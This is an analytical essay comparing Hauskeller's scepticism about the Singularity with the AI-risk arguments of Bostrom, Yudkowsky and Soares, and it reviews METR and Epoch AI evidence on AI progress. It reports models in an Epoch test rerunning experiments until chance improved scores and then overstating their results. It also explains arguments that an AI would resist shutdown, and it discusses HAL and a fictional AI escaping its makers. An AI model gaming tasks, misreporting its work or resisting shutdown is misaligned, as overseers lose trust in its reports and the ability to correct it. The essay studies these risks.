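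Hauskeller and McNease then say that AI systems might produce better systems and so set off an intelligence explosion. Generalising from AlphaGo, they think a machine that reached human-level intelligence would probably soon surpass it. That generalisation needs more support than they give it. A Go program can play itself millions of times and learn after every game which side won, whereas scientists often wait years to find out whether an idea was any good, and may still disagree.

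They also think the idea of the Singularity describes our growing inability to understand and keep up with the machines we make, which is real whether or not the event occurs. After making the case for acceleration, they say that the law may not be a law, and they leave the question open.

Given these concessions, the charge that the Singularity is based on myth rather than evidence applies better to the promised outcome than to the acceleration of technology. Faster computers and stronger Go programs are not evidence that technology will save us and free us from our bodies.

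### How fast AI has progressed since

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. Its researchers time human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and have an AI system attempt the same ones. They then estimate the system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, and the system is usually several times faster.

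METR once estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. The forecasting essay *METR Time Horizons* noted that by early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, no slowdown had appeared. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

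The record supports Hauskeller and McNease, though in a way they may not have expected, because an exponential forecaster who held the doubling time d constant at seven months would have predicted far too little progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

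The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. In March METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, but the error range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the tests contained few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, though a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart may therefore not represent steady progress in ability.

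It is also unclear how well the chart reflects ordinary work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, as a game of Go does. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer, more open-ended tasks for their November update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers. The researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 and 41 times longer than those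 the companies report.

### Can AI speed up its own development?

An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a direct test of this, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch asked two leading models to invent a new training technique and gave each 3,000 hours on specialised chips. It compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, apparently by reusing older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and wrote reports that overstated the success and originality of their work. Newer models whose training data probably included the human technique still did not fully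 match it.

Epoch used only one technique as its benchmark, and the test required a model to carry out a whole project alone. AI could speed up research long before it can do that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself, though with less confidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

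OpenAI's figures show a similar trend. The company measured how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of its own code before they were trained for particular tasks. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the models' error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

If such a speed-up compounded, the results would be extreme. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But a speed-up need not compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments.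 This is a dispute about p in Kurzweil's equation. A doubled speed shows that AI is contributing to research, but it does not show whether each improvement will make the next one easier or harder to find.

Commentators draw opposite conclusions from such evidence. Mowshowitz writes that if recent trends continued, AI that improves itself without human help might be less than a year away. He sees no clear bottleneck, but adds that one could still appear and that the estimates could be wrong.

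Naam argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, implies task lengths more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google report, and he finds that the gap is growing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

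Much of the disagreement is over whether AI's rapid gains on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to work that needs judgement. If they do, human-level AI may arrive even before 2029, the date Kurzweil predicts.

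## How his views compare with those of AI-risk writers

Several writers fear that AI will wipe us out once it overtakes us. The most influential is Bostrom, whose vision of posthuman bliss Hauskeller criticised in 2012. Hauskeller has written very little about Bostrom's warnings. He responds to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the danger, in the chapter "What Is It Like to be a Bot?". He wrote it in 2019 for Dainton, Slocombe and Tanyi's *Minding the Future* (2021), a collection on AI and science fiction. The University of Liverpool's *Research outputs* page lists nothing by him on AI after 2021. Yudkowsky's main book on the subject, written with Nate Soares, came out in 2025, so a comparison between them and Hauskeller has to rely on texts he wrote in response to others.

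### How an AI could kill everyone without malice

Bostrom does not hold that superintelligence must end badly. According to Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he thinks it could rid the world of disease, hunger and even pain, or it could take over and kill many or all of us. His reasons for taking the second possibility seriously, as the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* sets them out, are roughly these:

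1. An intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and the resulting machine could bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control.
2. A system's intelligence does not settle what it ultimately aims at. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Whatever a system aims at, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its aims and gains resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
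4. So human extinction is a plausible default outcome.

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could harm people without any malice towards them. It would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off, and it could use the land and energy they need to live.

The second step does not explain why a superintelligence would have harmful goals, since intelligence that is compatible with almost any goal is also compatible with harmless ones. Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to give a reason in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that developers do not write an AI's goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and they cannot tell from the numbers what the system will pursue in new circumstances.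 Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but did not stop them from inventing contraception. They expect a similar mismatch in any superintelligence that developers build with anything like present methods, so they treat extinction as close to certain, whereas Bostrom called it plausible.

The third step works best for goals that have no limit. A system that has to book one flight gains little by seizing a power station. Bostrom replies that even a machine with a modest goal can have a reason to keep acting, because it can always become slightly more certain that it has succeeded. That is true of a machine that tries to maximise a probability, but it is much less clear that developers would have to build such a machine.

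### Machines that think for themselves

Hauskeller is also alarmed, but for a different reason. He thinks today's AI is intelligent only in the way that plastic flowers are flowers. AlphaGo can find moves that no human had thought of, but it will never decide that Go is boring and take up something else. He thinks a truly intelligent machine would be conscious and would judge for itself what matters. He doubts that anyone will build one, though he sees no grounds for ruling it out, and he thinks such a machine would pose an "incalculable risk".

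He argues that human values come from the kind of life we lead, with our bodies, emotions and biological history. A bat shares enough of this for us to form some idea of its experience, but a thinking machine would share almost none of it. We therefore have no reason to expect a machine to value what we value. Even when we fear that machines would resent being slaves, we assume they would see slavery as we do.

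Most of Hauskeller's examples come from novels. HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills members of his crew because they are about to disconnect him and he has a mission to complete. Hauskeller calls him "murderous, but not evil". This is very close to Bostrom's third step, but Hauskeller instead emphasises that HAL does not care about the things humans care about and so cannot know the right thing to do.

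Adam, the android in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019), has the opposite fault of being too good. His makers gave him a desire to do right. He quickly absorbs a great deal of human learning and concludes that only human extinction would end suffering. He gives his owner's money to good causes and makes sure the owner's girlfriend goes to prison for framing a rapist who had escaped punishment. Hauskeller uses Adam to argue against philosophers who hope that dispassionate machines will give us better moral advice. He says morality is a matter of human bias in favour of life over death and happiness over pain, and a completely unbiased adviser would have neither preference.

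Hauskeller cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the claim that intelligence and final goals vary independently, and he doesn't dispute it. But he thinks the main problem is that intelligent beings question any values that others give them. He seems not to notice how much this conflicts with Bostrom's view. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to protect its goals from change, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would make fewer of them if that goal changed. If Bostrom is right, developers who gave a machine the right goals at the start would have solved most of the problem. Hauskeller expects the machine to reconsider its goals, so if he is right, developers can't make it safe just by choosing the right ones at the start.

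One of the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is that developers should design highly autonomous AI so that its goals are sure to align with human values. Hauskeller concludes that this principle "demands the impossible", because a machine cannot be both highly autonomous and certain to agree with us. He illustrates the difficulty with Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots must obey laws against harming humans. One robot reasons that robots are the true humans, and that the laws therefore protect robots first.

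This is convincing if "autonomous" means free to revise one's own values, but then it is almost true by definition. Engineers usually call a system autonomous if it can work for a long time without supervision. Such a machine might run a power grid for years without ever considering what the grid is for. Hauskeller would not count it as truly intelligent, so his definition of intelligence leaves out the machines that Bostrom fears most, such as his paperclip machine. Certainty is also a very high standard. We cannot be certain that any particular adult will never commit murder, but we have good reason to trust most adults not to.

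Hauskeller raises one worry that the risk argument leaves out. He has opposed proposals to make people morally better by force, because he values their freedom to choose wrongly, and he asks why we don't have the same scruples about making it impossible for a thinking machine to choose wrongly. He tentatively answers that we trust machines even less than we trust one another.

### Can anyone predict the outcome?

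Hauskeller and McNease call the world after the Singularity a blank. Bostrom is much more confident about predicting the distant future. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes him as saying that humanity's very long-term future "may be relatively easy to predict". He means that there are only a few possible final outcomes, even if many routes lead to them. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009) he reduced these outcomes to extinction, repeated collapse, a lasting plateau and posthumanity.

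Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can predict where each molecule will go, but everyone knows the ice will melt. Likewise, a beginner playing against a chess program cannot predict its moves, since that would require playing as well as the program, but can safely predict that it will win.

These comparisons answer the claim that we can know nothing about what lies beyond the horizon, but they do less to show that we would lose. In chess, we know the program's goal and that it is incompatible with ours. People dispute what a superintelligence's goals would be and whether they would be incompatible with ours. The comparison supports the prediction that such a machine would achieve its goals, but not that this would leave no room for us.

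Yudkowsky and Soares base that second prediction on the claim that very few possible goals include human welfare. Hauskeller's argument about alien forms of life supports a similar conclusion. But developers do not pick goals at random, and today's leading models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which gives them some connection with human values even though they have no human body. Hauskeller saw this possibility, since Adam learns in much the same way, and he is right that it guarantees nothing. But it makes an outcome between Adam and an ordinary decent person more likely than if machines started from scratch.

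### Whether a good outcome would be worth having

Bostrom wants a posthuman future and warns that we may never reach it. In an interview, the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he explains that an existential risk threatens human extinction and the destruction of our long-term prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he also counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity survives but its technology never comes close to the limit of what is possible. Hauskeller recommends that we learn to live with our vulnerability. If everyone took this advice and gave up advanced technology for good, Bostrom would have to call the result an existential catastrophe, though of a different kind from extinction.

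Bostrom fears that we will miss the posthuman future or build a terrible version of it. Hauskeller doubts that we should want such a future even if everything goes to plan. Most of his worries about meaning would remain even if a perfectly obedient superintelligence abolished ageing and hardship, which would resolve all of Bostrom's worries about control.

Hauskeller is surprisingly relaxed, though, about the prospect of beings superior to us. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argued that radical enhancement might create "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ordinary persons, and that we should avoid any action that risks creating them. Agar feared that post-persons would be justified in sacrificing us whenever it brought them a large enough benefit, not only in an emergency.

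Hauskeller replied in *The Moral Status of Post-Persons* (2013). He sees no good grounds for expecting enhanced people to have a higher moral status, and denies that it would be wrong to create them even if they did. He says people mostly use "moral status" as shorthand for differences in capacity that seem to matter morally. A rock has none, because it cannot feel or think and nothing we do affects it. On this account, post-persons would have a higher status only if they had some capacity that made harming them worse than harming us, and greater intelligence may not be enough.

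Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, was less relaxed. He marvelled that Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom could contemplate human obsolescence so willingly.

Hauskeller's reply to Agar does not address the danger that Bostrom describes. Agar asked whether our successors would have the right to sacrifice us, but a machine powerful enough to take over the world's resources would not need that right. Hauskeller's greater alarm in the later chapter is consistent with this, because enhanced people would still have human bodies and a human past, while a thinking machine would have neither.

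### Is the prophecy of doom a myth too?

Hauskeller traces the hope of posthuman bliss to Cockaigne and the alchemists. A sceptic can trace the fear of superintelligence in the same way, to Frankenstein, the golem of Jewish legend and the Last Judgement.

Zimmerman (2008), in *The Singularity*, looks for the origins of both in Christian theology. He links Kurzweil to *theosis*, the doctrine that human beings can become like God. Martin Luther wrote in 1515 that God became man so that man should become God. The philosopher Hegel, who trained as a Lutheran theologian, turned this into a theory of history in which God becomes fully conscious only through the development of humanity. Kurzweil expects our posthuman descendants to fill the universe with intelligence until it "wakes up", and says this is about as close to God as he can imagine.

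Zimmerman sees a threat of extinction in this story of salvation. Hegel accepted that the great figures of history harm many innocent people. Zimmerman worries that people who believe they are serving a cosmic purpose could likewise accept the end of humanity for its sake, and he notes that more than a few posthumanists do regard evolution as indifferent to whatever came before. Bostrom's four steps do not mention this danger from human believers.

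Bareis and Ackerl argue that the narrative of catastrophic AI already affects policy and shifts power. They cite Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who in September 2023 quoted a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The fear can fairly be judged in the same way as Bostrom's hopes, by how much of a person's confidence would remain without the story. It holds up better than the hopes because none of the four steps depends on Frankenstein, and people can dispute each of them with ordinary evidence. Zimmerman himself reaches something like the second step from history. He denies that moral growth must accompany intelligence, and points to the German doctors who experimented on prisoners of the Nazis.

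Someone who promises paradise in return for large risks should show that paradise is likely, but someone who warns of extinction need only show that the chance of it is too large to ignore.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than this and claim near certainty. Part of their book is a fictional story about an AI that escapes its makers and causes our extinction. They offer it as one of many possible illustrations, but a vivid story can make an outcome feel more probable even though every added detail makes that exact sequence of events less probable. Hauskeller's chapter has the same weakness. The novels it discusses show that a well-meaning machine could be dangerous, but they are little evidence of how often one would be. Hauskeller himself notes that Asimov used the gaps in his robots' laws to generate plots, which gave Asimov little reason to write about robots that obeyed the laws without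 trouble.

### What current models do

Experience with real systems is a better guide than fiction. Owen and Bye described an Epoch AI test in which researchers wanted two leading models to find a better training technique. The models instead repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and then overstated what they had achieved.

This supports one part of the risk argument, that a system can fail to do what people want without any malice. It resembles the mismatch that Yudkowsky and Soares describe more than the danger Hauskeller has in mind, since nothing suggests that the models questioned their task or adopted values of their own. It does not show that the models have lasting goals or would resist being switched off. It also does not show what a superintelligence would do, since a far more capable system might not need to cheat, or might cheat without anyone noticing.

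### "Wait and see"

Hauskeller and McNease count human extinction among the possible outcomes, and they end their essay in The Philosophers' Magazine by saying that we will just have to wait and see. That is a sensible answer to whether Kurzweil's law will hold, but it would be poor advice about extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the result.

A simple calculation shows what the advice would require. Let p be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone if nobody takes precautions, L the loss if it does, r the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and c the cost of the precaution. On average, the precaution is worth its cost when

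r × p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (r × L).

Suppose that slowing AI down would cause ten million deaths by delaying cures, but would cut by a tenth the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people. Waiting is then the better choice only if the probability of that catastrophe is above 1.25 percent (10 million divided by 800 million). These figures are invented, but any others would also produce some threshold. Hauskeller and McNease cannot say that the probability is above it, since they hold that nobody can assign a probability at all.

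Their position does not support precaution either. If we really knew nothing, we could not know whether a given precaution would reduce the risk or increase it. The formula also has a well-known defect, since a large enough L can justify almost any sacrifice even when the probability is minute. But we are not completely ignorant, because we can study the systems that come before a superintelligence. Waiting makes sense if people use the time to study them and have decided in advance which findings would make them stop.

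It would be unfair to treat the last line of a short magazine essay as a policy, since Hauskeller's other work points towards caution. He criticised Agar for setting aside the precautionary principle in 2004, and in the 2021 chapter he says that we are "quite right to be concerned" about genuinely intelligent machines. He still doesn't say what anyone should do about them.

The AI-risk writers say what should be done about advanced AI. In his 2015 paper *Superintelligence*, Goertzel, an AI researcher and critic of Bostrom, reads Bostrom as wanting to regulate advanced AI heavily, and perhaps to restrict it to a small group of government-approved researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops the development of superintelligence everywhere.

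The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, takes a more moderate view. Its *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) advises policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms for now, but to develop safeguards as AI approaches human intelligence. AI has come much closer to human intelligence since then.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to sharing Hauskeller's distrust of predictions of salvation and doom. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society only as fast as people and organisations could adapt, and they think people can remain in control of it. Unlike Hauskeller, they draw practical conclusions, recommending policies that make society more resilient and warning that drastic measures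 against superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Their proposals would be useful under many different forecasts. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would help whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. But resilience means recovering from damage, and it works only if the damage leaves people able to recover. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that we would not get a second chance against a superintelligence. The choice between the two policies therefore depends largely on how suddenly such a machine could appear and how much warning we would get from weaker systems first.
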